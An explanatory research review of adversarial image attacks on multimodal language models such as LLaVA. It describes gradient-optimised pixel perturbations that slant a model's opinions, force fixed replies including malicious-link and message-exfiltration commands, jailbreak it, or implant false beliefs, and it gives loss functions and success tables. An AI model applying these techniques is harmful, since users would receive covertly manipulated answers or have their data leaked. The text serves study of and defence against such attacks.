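# Preference hijacking of multimodal language models at inference time

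## How an image can change what a multimodal model prefers to say

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and responds in text. Most questions about a photograph have more than one acceptable answer. For example, a busy street can be described as lively or overcrowded. In preference hijacking, an attacker alters the image so that the model's answer still fits the question but favors the view the attacker chose. The attacker doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

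Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025) named the attack in *Phi*. In one demonstration, they showed LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a photograph of a city street at night and asked what the picture tells us about city life. The model described bright lights, tall buildings and a "vibrant atmosphere". When they gave it a copy with slightly shifted pixel colours, it described a "distorted, claustrophobic, and even dystopian view of city life".

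The researchers worry that somebody could plant an altered landscape photo on a travel site, so that when a traveller shows it to a model and asks whether the place is worth a visit, the model criticizes the place. They tested something close to this. Asked about a sea view, LLaVA-1.5 called it "really dull and somewhat depressing". The alteration in that test was a visible border around the picture, so the city street example is the one that shows what a faint change can do.

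### How an image reaches the language model

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, so an image has to become vectors of the same kind. The usual first step comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which cuts the picture into square patches and feeds them as a sequence to a transformer, the type of network that language models also use. An image of height $h$ and width $w$, cut into patches of side $p$, yields $hw/p^2$ patches, and each one flattens into $cp^2$ numbers, where $c$ is the number of colour channels (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). LLaVA-1.5 cuts images of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of side 14, which makes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches of 588 numbers each. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) also gives 576 as the number of vectors produced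 from these patches.

A vision encoder does the work in between. LLaVA uses CLIP, a network that learned from pairs of images and captions, and its output is one feature vector per patch. These vectors do not yet match the ones that the language model uses for words, so a projection converts them. In the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, the projection is a single matrix:

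$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the encoder, $Z_v$ is the features, and $H_v$ is the vectors that go to the language model. In the first stage of training, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They liken this to training a tokenizer for pictures. LLaVA-1.5 replaces $W$ with a small two-layer network. The image vectors are in the same sequence as the word vectors of the question, and the same layers process both.

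Newer models keep this basic design and add to it. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2-by-2 block of features into one visual token and adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related scheme in the Granite models. The answer is still computed from the pixels through an unbroken chain of arithmetic, which is all the attack requires. Schlarmann and Hein (2026) used this chain to attack Qwen3-VL in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*.

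Word vectors come from a fixed list, one for each token in the vocabulary, while image vectors can take a practically continuous range of values, including values that no sentence would produce. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, connect this with "soft prompts", vectors that researchers tune directly to steer a language model. A user can't type a soft prompt into a chat window but can upload a suitably altered picture, which has much the same effect.

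### Output preference as a difference in log-probability

The model produces its answer one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $q$ about an image $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid q, x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid q, y_{<l}, x)$$

The symbol $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written. The image $x$ appears in every factor, so changing the image can affect any word. Because a product of many small numbers quickly becomes too small to work with, Schlarmann and Hein, like most people in the field, use its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

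A model's *output preference* between two answers $a$ and $b$ is then a difference:

$$\log p(a \mid q, x) - \log p(b \mid q, x)$$

If it is positive, the model is more likely to produce $a$. The word "preference" carries no claim that the model wants anything.

Suppose a favourable answer about a beach has a log-probability of −20 and an unfavourable one −22. The favourable answer is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the unfavourable one. If an altered copy of the photo changes the log-probabilities to −21.5 and −20.5, the unfavourable answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the favourable one. The favourable answer is now about 4.5 times less likely than before and the unfavourable one about 4.5 times more likely, so the odds have changed by a factor of about 20. In a 40-token answer, a shift of 1.5 changes each token's probability by only about 4% on average.

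The toy case is a simplification because it compares the odds of two exact wordings, which differ from the odds that the model will praise or criticise the beach. There are so many ways to do either that both answers are extremely improbable (the likelier one on the original photo has a chance of about two in a billion). Longer answers also tend to score lower because their probabilities are products of more factors. An attacker needs a shift that carries over from the example answers to the many other wordings with the same slant, and only experiments can show whether it does.

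### Why the pixels can be optimised

Training a neural network means computing how a small change in each weight would alter a loss, a number that is high when the output is far from the wanted one, and then adjusting the weights to lower the loss. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. The same calculation, continued back through the language model, the projection and the encoder, gives the sensitivity of the loss to every pixel. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to lower the loss.

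Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't shift a word like "beach" slightly towards a worse review. The attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the result, and the swaps often garble the sentence. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo, 2023) found that the text attacks then available were too weak to break aligned models reliably, while altered images easily made multimodal models produce harmful output. But it also found, by brute force, damaging text inputs that the automated attacks had missed. The result therefore shows a difference in how easy attacks are to find, and gives no reason to think that models are inherently more robust to text.

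The standard search method for images is *projected gradient descent*. It starts from some perturbation $h$, the change to be added to the image, and repeats one update:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(h - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_h \mathcal{L})\big)$$

Each step works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$, then moves the value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. It cuts the total change back to the limit $\varepsilon$ wherever it has gone over, and a second cut keeps every colour value within the valid range. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 such steps per image, which took about an hour and a half on two graphics processors for LLaVA. The attacker does this once, before any user is involved.

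The limit $\varepsilon$ is the *pixel budget*. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 in either direction, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A budget of 16/255 allows changes twice as large, up to roughly 6% of the full range.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A 336-by-336 image has 338,688 colour values. If $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the log-odds between two answers to colour value $i$, on a scale where the full range is 1, then the largest shift a budget allows is approximately

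$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

and the attacker reaches it by pushing every value to its limit in the helpful direction. Take an average sensitivity of 0.0003, a figure invented for this example, which would mean that driving one colour value from nothing to full strength barely registers. At 8/255 the sum still comes to 3.2, and the beach example needed only 3. Real networks are not linear, and so the search takes thousands of small steps instead of a single large one.

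Lan and colleagues tested their attack on the city photograph at several budgets. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade LLaVA's answers from 1 (complimentary) to 5 (detailed disparagement). The average grade was 1.02 at a budget of 1/255, 2.22 at 8/255, 4.00 at 16/255 and 4.52 at 64/255. About half of the rise came between 8/255 and 16/255, and they settled on 16/255. This threshold is probably specific to that model and goal. Schlarmann and Hein, who wanted one particular recommendation instead of a general slant, succeeded with 8/255 on newer models.

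### What the attacker has to know

The gradient depends on the model's weights, so the attacker needs a copy of them to compute it. Researchers call this *white-box* access, and Lan and colleagues assume it throughout. Anyone can download LLaVA or Qwen, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. They do not assume that the attacker knows what the user will ask, which is realistic for an image left on a public website.

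With *grey-box* access, the attacker has the weights of the model the target was built from, but not the target's own weights. An example is someone attacking a company's private fine-tuned version of a public model. Schlarmann and Hein report that their images kept working on fine-tuned variants. With *black-box* access, the attacker has neither set of weights. The attacker makes the image on some other model and hopes for *transfer*, meaning that the image also works on the target.

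The images transfer unevenly to other models. Zhang and colleagues used one version of MiniGPT-4, an open model, to make images that push answers towards a negative tone. These images raised the share of negative answers from 12% to 43% on a smaller version of MiniGPT-4, and from 26% to 42% on InstructBLIP, another open model. On GPT-4o the share barely changed, from 5% to 6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unknown image preprocessing or a different encoder may explain this. The test therefore gives little evidence that the attack works on proprietary models.

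### What counts as success, and what is a different attack

Lan and colleagues set three conditions. The answer must lean towards the attacker's target, the answer must be coherent and relevant to both the question and the original image, and the altered image must look like the original. They express the last condition as a limit on how much any colour value can change.

The second condition is the hardest to meet, and Lan and colleagues have weaker evidence for it than for the first. They had GPT-4o grade answers for negative tone and rich detail, but not for whether they plausibly described the picture. Some of the published examples are clumsy. The answer about the sea view ends with a puzzling remark about having fewer pictures to look at, and another answer, about a city, contains a swear word that would make most users suspicious. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack has almost the same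 three aims, did test relevance separately, and ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers to their altered images relevant to the question and the picture. For the third condition, Lan and colleagues use a limit on pixel changes as a stand-in for what people notice, but report no test with human viewers.

These conditions distinguish preference hijacking from a *jailbreak*, in which the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. A jailbreaker does not care whether the answer relates to the image. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same relevance check to answers produced with images from an earlier jailbreak method, ChatGPT judged none of them relevant. Preference hijacking is normally an *indirect attack*, in which a third party plants the image and the user is the victim, so an irrelevant answer would reveal the attack.

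In a *backdoor* or *data poisoning* attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the model misbehaves, often only when a trigger appears. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, point to commercial fine-tuning services as one way attackers can do this. Preference hijacking does not alter training, so a developer who audits the training data and the weights will find nothing wrong. The influence comes from the image, so a new conversation without that image is unaffected.

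The distinction between preference hijacking and *prompt injection* is less clear. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model processes, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Zhang and colleagues describe their altered images as a stronger form of prompt injection, because each one encodes an instruction such as "answer with a negative spin". Lan and colleagues instead train the perturbation on pairs of example answers, without any instruction. This could matter because a model may not follow an instruction it is given. When Lan and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 the unaltered city photograph with a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it to be critical and dwell on flaws, it still described a lively street full of people enjoying themselves. An attack that only encoded that instruction in the image would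 presumably have produced the same cheerful answer.

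## Images that impose a fixed text, an instruction or a point of view

Preference hijacking grew out of cruder attacks. The simplest makes a model give the same reply whatever the user asks. A subtler attack makes the image work like an instruction hidden from the user. An even subtler one uses the image to give the model a point of view while the model still answers questions about the picture. These attacks work very well when the reply can ignore the user's question, but much less well when the reply has to address it.

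### One reply to every question

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, set out a general method for imposing a reply, which they had first circulated in 2023. They call it Behaviour Matching. The attacker decides what the model should output for each of many user prompts, then searches for one image that brings about all of those outputs:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, c),\; B(c)\big)$$

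Here $C$ is the set of prompts, $B(c)$ is the wanted output for prompt $c$, and $M(x,c)$ denotes the model's token probabilities given image $x$ and prompt $c$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy, which for a fixed target text is its negative log-probability. The attacker computes it by feeding the model the target text and reading off the probability of each next token. This method, called teacher forcing, avoids generating a reply at every step of the search.

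Summing over prompts makes the image work with questions the attacker did not foresee. Bailey and colleagues trained on 52,000 requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training chatbots, and tested on up to 1,000 others. Their target was a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, built on Meta's Llama 2. It was a strong open model in 2023 but is long out of date.

They tried three behaviours. In the first, the model had to answer every prompt with a sentence directing the user to a malicious website, and only an exact match counted as a success. In the second, it had to output a command that emails the user's message to the attacker, so part of the output changed with each prompt. The third was a jailbreak, tested on a separate set of harmful requests. The table gives the success rates in per cent. A patch is a square of pixels that the attacker can set freely, while the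 rest of the image stays unchanged.

| Limit on the change | Fixed sentence | Email command | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 |
| 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 |
| 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Patch in a fixed place, 60 pixels wide | 95 | 4 | not run |
| Patch in a fixed place, 100 pixels wide | 100 | 92 | not run |
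| Patch in a random place, 160 pixels wide | 98 | 0 | not run |
| Patch in a random place, 200 pixels wide | 99 | 36 | not run |

The fixed-sentence attack never works at a perturbation limit of 2/255 but nearly always works at 4/255. The jailbreak works less well when the limit is removed. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They had trained the image to make the model begin with "Sure, here is", and when the image could be changed freely enough, the model produced those words and then stopped.

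The patch tests imitate an attacker who controls one picture on a web page that a model sees in a screenshot. A 60-pixel patch, which covers 7% of the image, is enough to make the model output the fixed sentence. If the attacker can't choose where the patch appears, it has to cover about half the image. Readable words such as "malware" and "download" appeared in these moving patches, along with what seems to be the Windows logo. A person would easily spot such a patch. Bailey and colleagues suspect that these features appear because a patch that could be anywhere can't exploit quirks tied to one position and has to use features that mean the same thing everywhere.

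They also compared images with an automated text attack that appends 32 optimised tokens to the user's message. The text attack succeeded 13.5% of the time on the fixed sentence, 0% on the email command and 82% on the jailbreak. The first figure exaggerates the gap, because most of the failed replies contained the target sentence but weren't exact matches, as stray tokens followed it.

In *Image Hijacks*, then, a fixed reply was already close to a solved problem for an attacker with the weights. Later work has made such images cheaper to produce and extended them to newer models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, introduced an attack called VMA and ran it on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. Projected gradient descent had failed them on LLaVA, so they replaced it with Adam, an optimiser that smooths the gradient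 over successive steps, and rewrote the image as

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{low}} + \sigma(z)\,(x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}})$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ are the darkest and brightest values that the pixel budget allows. The image stays within the budget for any value of $z$, so the search never has to clip pixel values.

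VMA succeeded in about 90% of 500 combinations of prompt, picture and target sentence, with GPT-4o as the judge. In one example, a photograph of a pasta dinner produced a caption about friends gathered around a pizza. With a perturbation size of 4/255, altered images also made all four models deny seeing an object that was plainly in the picture, on about 99% or more of 518 photographs. Wang, Wang and colleagues present VMA as the first attack to control every token of the output, which is hard to reconcile with the exact matches in *Image Hijacks*.

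A more important difference is that VMA optimises each image for a single prompt. Its developers show a few images that work with two wordings of one question, but give no success rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured one in *Attention Hijacking*. They optimised an image for each of 100 picture-question pairs, then asked the original question, five rewordings and five unrelated questions. They did this for five target replies, from "None." to a 17-word apology, using a budget of 16/255 and counting only exact matches as successes. The table compares the success rates of VMA and their own attack, in per cent.

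| Model | Attack | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | VMA | 98.8 | 51.2 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5 | VMA | 94.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 97.8 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VMA | 85.6 | 15.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88.0 | 79.0 | 66.2 |

Just rewording the question defeats VMA almost every time on InternVL-2.5, another open model. A high success rate on the prompt used in training is therefore weak evidence that an image left on a public website would work.

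The second attack gets its name from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. Every layer has several attention heads, which make this calculation in parallel. Wang, Liu and colleagues watched ordinary attacks on InternVL-2.5 and noticed that in some heads the reply came to depend mainly on the image. When a new question left this pattern intact, the attack still worked. When the question disrupted it, the attack failed. They therefore added a term to the loss that enforces the pattern:

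$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = \sum_{l,h} \sum_{y} \max\!\left(0,\; r - \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{img}\to y}}{\bar{A}_{\text{txt}\to y} + \tau}\right)^{2}$$

For each chosen head $h$ in layer $l$ and each token $y$ of the target reply, $\bar{A}_{\text{img}\to y}$ is the average attention to an image token and $\bar{A}_{\text{txt}\to y}$ is the average attention to a question token. The small constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. The penalty vanishes once the ratio reaches $r$, which is set to 1.5. Because these are averages per token, the total attention to the image can exceed the total attention to the question by much more than this ratio. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so with a 20-token question the image would receive about 43 times as much attention as the question.

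When Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the attention term in a test on InternVL-2.5, success on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14%. Success on reworded questions fell only to 90.7%, so the rest of the method handles most rewordings without the term. Their comparison doesn't establish whether more training prompts could have the same effect as the attention term. They used at most six questions per image, whereas Bailey and colleagues used tens of thousands and achieved 94% or more on unseen prompts without manipulating attention.

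Neither approach transfers well between models. Images that Bailey and colleagues made on LLaVA never produced the fixed sentence on BLIP-2, a different open model. An image they trained on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together worked on both but failed on BLIP-2. Wang, Liu and colleagues found only weak transfer from InternVL-2.5 to other models.

A more basic problem with using Attention Hijacking for preference hijacking is that it reduces the influence of the user's question, while a slanted answer has to fit the question to be believable. A few fixed replies fit almost any question. One of the targets was "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", which a user could easily take for an ordinary refusal. But a fixed opinion about a beach would look absurd if the user asked about parking.

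### Copying the effect of an instruction

To make a model behave as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, an attacker using Behaviour Matching would need a large set of conversations in which the model consistently gets this wrong, and these are laborious to write. Telling the model in a sentence is much easier, so Bailey and colleagues looked for an image that has the same effect as the sentence.

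Earlier researchers tried and failed to influence the model with an image whose vectors resemble those of the sentence, and Bailey and colleagues also failed in informal tests. Image vectors and word vectors occupy separate regions, a problem known as the modality gap, and the search could not bring them close enough together to change the model's behaviour.

Their alternative, Prompt Matching, copies what the sentence does to the output. The target behaviour is

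$$B_p(c) = M(I,\; p + c)$$

where $p$ is the instruction, $I$ is an ordinary image and $p + c$ is the instruction followed by the user's prompt. The attacker runs the model with the instruction in place and records its probabilities. The attacker then removes the instruction and adjusts the image until the model gives the same probabilities without it. In this case the loss compares whole distributions:

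$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l}\sum_{v} P_l(v)\,\log Q_l(v)$$

At position $l$ of the reply, $P_l(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ with the instruction, and $Q_l(v)$ is its probability with the altered image instead.

If the attacker had recorded only the text that the model wrote, most of the information would have been lost. For example, when asked "What is the capital of the United States?", the model answers "Washington" whether or not it has just read that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The text therefore shows no effect of the instruction, but the probabilities may. If the instruction raised the chance of "Rome" as the first word from 0.01% to 0.2% (invented figures), a sampled answer would almost never reveal this twentyfold increase.

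The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a token's raw score is $Q_l(v) - P_l(v)$, and the search moves the score in the opposite direction. If the target is the full distribution, the search pushes the probability of "Rome" up from 0.01% towards 0.2%. If the target is the sampled text, "Rome" has a target probability of zero, so the search pushes it down, which nudges the image slightly the wrong way. The full distribution gives the right direction for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

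Bailey and colleagues make this argument partly by analogy with distillation, in which one network learns from another's probabilities. They do not report a run on sampled text to confirm that it holds for images. Their training data also included more direct help. Besides the 52,000 Alpaca requests, it had 30,000 prompts that asked the model to repeat its previous sentence, and a model that obeys such a prompt recites the instruction itself.

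They tested the result on 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower stands, and graded the replies by hand. The written instruction worked on all 20. The image worked on 85% when there was no limit on how much the pixels could change. It also changed answers about facts that weren't in the instruction. For example, the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower. Success fell to 70% with a limit of 64/255 on the pixel changes, 40% at 32/255, 10% at 16/255 and 5% at 8/255.

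*Image Hijacks* presents every attack type in its abstract as more than 80% successful and as needing only small changes to the image. Both claims hold for images that force a fixed sentence, but no single image meant to instil a false belief about the Eiffel Tower meets both. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, LLaVA recited the fixed sentence on 99% of unseen prompts but almost never acted on the false belief. Forcing a sentence only requires making one sequence of tokens likely, whereas instilling a belief requires changing many different answers without affecting the others. Preference hijacking has a similar requirement, so the Eiffel Tower results better indicate how hard it looked in 2023.

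### A slant that still fits the picture

Zhang and colleagues came closer to it with altered images that they call self-interpreting because each contains a hidden "meta-instruction" about how to answer. For each of 15 photographs from standard collections, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions about the main object and then answer them with the chosen slant. They regenerated a set of answers if fewer than 80% passed an automatic check for the slant. They used 40% of the question-answer pairs for training and the rest for testing.

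The search then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes these slanted answers likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_i -\log p\big(y_i^{(z)} \mid q_i,\; x + \delta\big)$$

Each question $q_i$ has its own answer $y_i^{(z)}$, written with the slant $z$. The structure is the same as in Behaviour Matching, but every target is now an answer to a question about the picture, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to keep the picture's content and change the tone. The main experiments used a budget of 32/255, twice the one that Lan and colleagues settled on.

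The twelve objectives were positive, negative and neutral sentiment; formal and informal style; English, French and Spanish; Republican and Democratic bias; and the insertion of an advertisement or a web link. Automatic classifiers graded sentiment, style and language. ChatGPT graded political bias and advertising, and an exact search checked for the links. The sentiment classifier was trained on tweets, which is not ideal for grading descriptions of photographs.

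Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that met the objective under three conditions: the original image, the original image plus a written instruction, and the altered image alone.

| Objective | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Informal | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
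| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| Republican | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Democratic | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
| Advertisement | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |

Zhang and colleagues describe all twelve objectives as comparable to written instructions, which overstates the results. Some objectives needed no attack, since the models already answered in English and nearly always formally. For the others, the images usually shifted the answers, but often in fewer than half the cases, and on InstructBLIP the image meant to make answers negative had the opposite effect. Fainter changes to the image worked less well. On MiniGPT-4, halving the perturbation budget to 16/255 cut positive answers from 44% to 26% and negative ones from 33% to 27%.

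They used several tests besides ChatGPT's judgement of relevance to check whether the altered image kept its meaning. In one, they asked each target model whether the correct label described the image. MiniGPT-4 agreed 67% of the time for altered images and 69% for the originals, LLaVA 96% and 100%, and InstructBLIP 83% and 93%. By this measure, the models still recognised the content of the altered images, though InstructBLIP did so less reliably than with the originals.

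The similarity scores are less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoder's features for the original and altered images, where a score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. On MiniGPT-4, the altered image scored 0.580, ordinary edits such as blurring, flipping or compressing the picture scored 0.685, and an unrelated picture scored 0.535. The altered image's score was therefore closer to that of an unrelated picture than to that of ordinary edits, and the same was true on InstructBLIP. On a pixel-level measure of structural similarity, the altered image came closer to ordinary edits, scoring 0.351 against their 0.378 on MiniGPT-4. But ordinary edits are a lenient comparison on that measure, because flipping or tilting a picture moves nearly every pixel.

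Their definition of success requires an answer to both have the slant and fit the question, yet they report the two rates separately. This hardly matters for positive sentiment on MiniGPT-4, because if 44% of answers are positive and about 96% are relevant, at least 40% must be both. For negative sentiment on LLaVA, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 2%. A failed attack can also easily score high on relevance, because an ordinary answer is relevant too.

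### Does the image need a model that follows instructions?

If an altered image is only an instruction in another form, it should fail wherever the written instruction fails. In Lan and colleagues' test, for example, the critical system prompt failed.

Prompt Matching has this limit by design, because the attacker copies the model's own response to a written instruction. If the model ignores the instruction, its response is of no use to the attacker. Bailey and colleagues therefore treat the written instruction's score as an upper bound on the attack's score.

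Zhang and colleagues describe their method as limited only by the model's ability to follow instructions, but their results contradict this. The altered image worked better than the written instruction in 25 of the 36 combinations of objective and model. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when told to and 21% of the time when shown the altered image. This is probably because ChatGPT wrote the training answers, so the image could be optimized to produce text that the target model would not have written on request. The model must still be capable of writing such text. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on image descriptions had suppressed abilities of the underlying Llama model, and that the altered images recover them.

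The count of 25 somewhat overstates how well the images did. Some of the wins are by a single percentage point, and one is the negative slant on InstructBLIP, where the image did worse than no attack. Each written instruction also had only one wording, whereas the search refined each image over 2,000 steps. InstructBLIP seems to have handled these instructions badly in general. It was formal only 13% of the time when told to be formal, compared with 94% when it received no instruction. These models were weak even by the standards of early 2025, and their failure to answer in Spanish on request is a poor guide to how a current model would respond.

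Even so, the results show that an image can sometimes do more than the equivalent instruction. They don't show that training on slanted answers is enough to change a model's opinions reliably. On LLaVA, written instructions worked better than the images for both kinds of political bias. Negative sentiment, the objective closest to the gloomy city street, rose only from 3% to 5% with the altured images, compared with 25% with the written instruction. The city street result was far stronger, but that test used a different version of the model, a different grader and a single photograph, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from Lan and colleagues' training method.

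## The Preference Hijacking method: training an image on paired answers

Lan and colleagues train an image on pairs of answers. Each question has a target answer with the slant the attacker wants and an opposite answer with the contrary slant. They search for pixels that make the target answer more likely and the opposite answer less likely. The earlier attacks used only the output the attacker wanted.

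The attacker has white-box access but doesn't control the question or the system prompt. People who run an open model on their own computers are especially exposed, because the attacker can test the image on an identical copy before posting it. Lan and colleagues studied only single questions and left longer conversations to later work.

### The training data

Each training example consists of an image $x$, a question $q$, a target answer $y_t$ and an opposite answer $y_o$. For the question about city life, the target answer describes it as hectic, overwhelming and impersonal, while the opposite answer describes it as vibrant and fast-paced. Both answers fit the picture, so they differ mainly in attitude. The opposite answer usually matches the view the model already favours.

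Some earlier work on steering language models used pairs that differed only in the letter of a multiple-choice option. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, showed why this can fail. They asked Llama 2 whether to keep a hoard of gold or report it, added the letter of the greedy option as its answer, and let the model continue. The model went on to recommend honesty, even when steered by a method built from such letters. They therefore trained on complete answers, and Phi, which has three of the same authors, does too.

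The table lists the sets that Lan and colleagues used.

| Set | What the target answers favour | Training pictures | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeking | Wanting money | None | 622 | 200 |
| Power-seeking | Wanting influence | None | 640 | 200 |
| Hallucination | Invented facts | None | 700 | 200 |
| City | Criticism | 1 | 210 | 54 |
| Pizza | Criticism | 1 | 105 | 34 |
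| Person | Criticism | 1 | 130 | 30 |
| Technology or nature | Technology | 1 | 150 | 44 |
| War or peace | War | 1 | 160 | 55 |
| Power or humility | Power | 1 | 160 | 45 |
| Landscapes | Criticism | 60 | 300 | 60 |
| Food | Criticism | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| People | Criticism | 50 | 250 | 50 |

The questions in the top three sets don't refer to a picture, so the image serves only to steer the answer. For the sets that offer a choice, such as war or peace, Lan and colleagues joined two pictures into one and asked the model questions like which scene it would want to be part of.

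The wealth and power questions come from Anthropic's Model-Written Evaluation Datasets, though Lan and colleagues at one point describe this source as human-written. For the sets with pictures, they used an unaligned model to write the answers, one without the safety training that makes most chatbots refuse or soften harmful requests. Cao and colleagues had made such a model for an earlier experiment by fine-tuning Llama 2 on a few harmful requests, each followed by the opening words of a compliant reply.

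During training, the attacker needs only the probability that the victim's model assigns to a target answer, so the model never has to write that answer. This probability is above zero even for text that the model would refuse to write. The method therefore avoids Prompt Matching's dependence on a model that obeys the instruction, but the pixels still have to raise the probability of such text enough to change what the model writes.

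### From training weights to training pixels

Phi's loss comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on people's judgements of paired answers. Before DPO, developers trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score highly on it without drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss.

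They assume that each answer $y$ to a prompt $q$ has a reward $R(q,y)$, and that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R(q,y_w) - R(q,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a model $\pi$ earns the highest possible reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward then follows from the two models' probabilities:

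$$R(q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)} + \beta \log Z(q)$$

The term $Z(q)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the developer can calculate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q)}\right)$$

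The developer lowers this loss by changing the weights of $\pi$. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

In Phi the weights stay fixed and the attacker changes the perturbation $h$. The same model supplies both sets of probabilities. With the altered image it takes the place of $\pi$, and with the clean image it takes the place of the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}(h) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_t \mid q, x+h)}{p(y_t \mid q, x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_o \mid q, x+h)}{p(y_o \mid q, x)}\right), \qquad \|h\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

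The fraction with $y_t$ compares the target answer's probability under the altered image with its probability under the clean one, so its logarithm is positive if the perturbation has made the answer more likely. The fraction with $y_o$ does the same for the opposite answer, and the minus sign makes the loss fall when that answer becomes less likely. The constant $\beta$ scales the difference, and $-\log\sigma$ turns it into a loss that approaches zero when the difference is large and positive and grows as it becomes more negative. The condition on the right is the pixel budget. The attacker averages the loss over many examples and lowers it by projected gradient descent.

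The main equation in *Phi* leaves $\beta$ out of the target term, but the algorithm in its appendix includes it in both terms. The form above follows the algorithm and agrees with DPO. If $\beta$ were 0.1, omitting it from the target term would make the target answer count ten times as much as the opposite answer, which would then have little influence on the search. The algorithm also mistakenly adds the gradient step, which must be subtracted to lower the loss.

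Cao and colleagues had already used almost the same loss to train a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations at one layer. Using a steering vector requires access to modify the running model, but an altered image works without that access.

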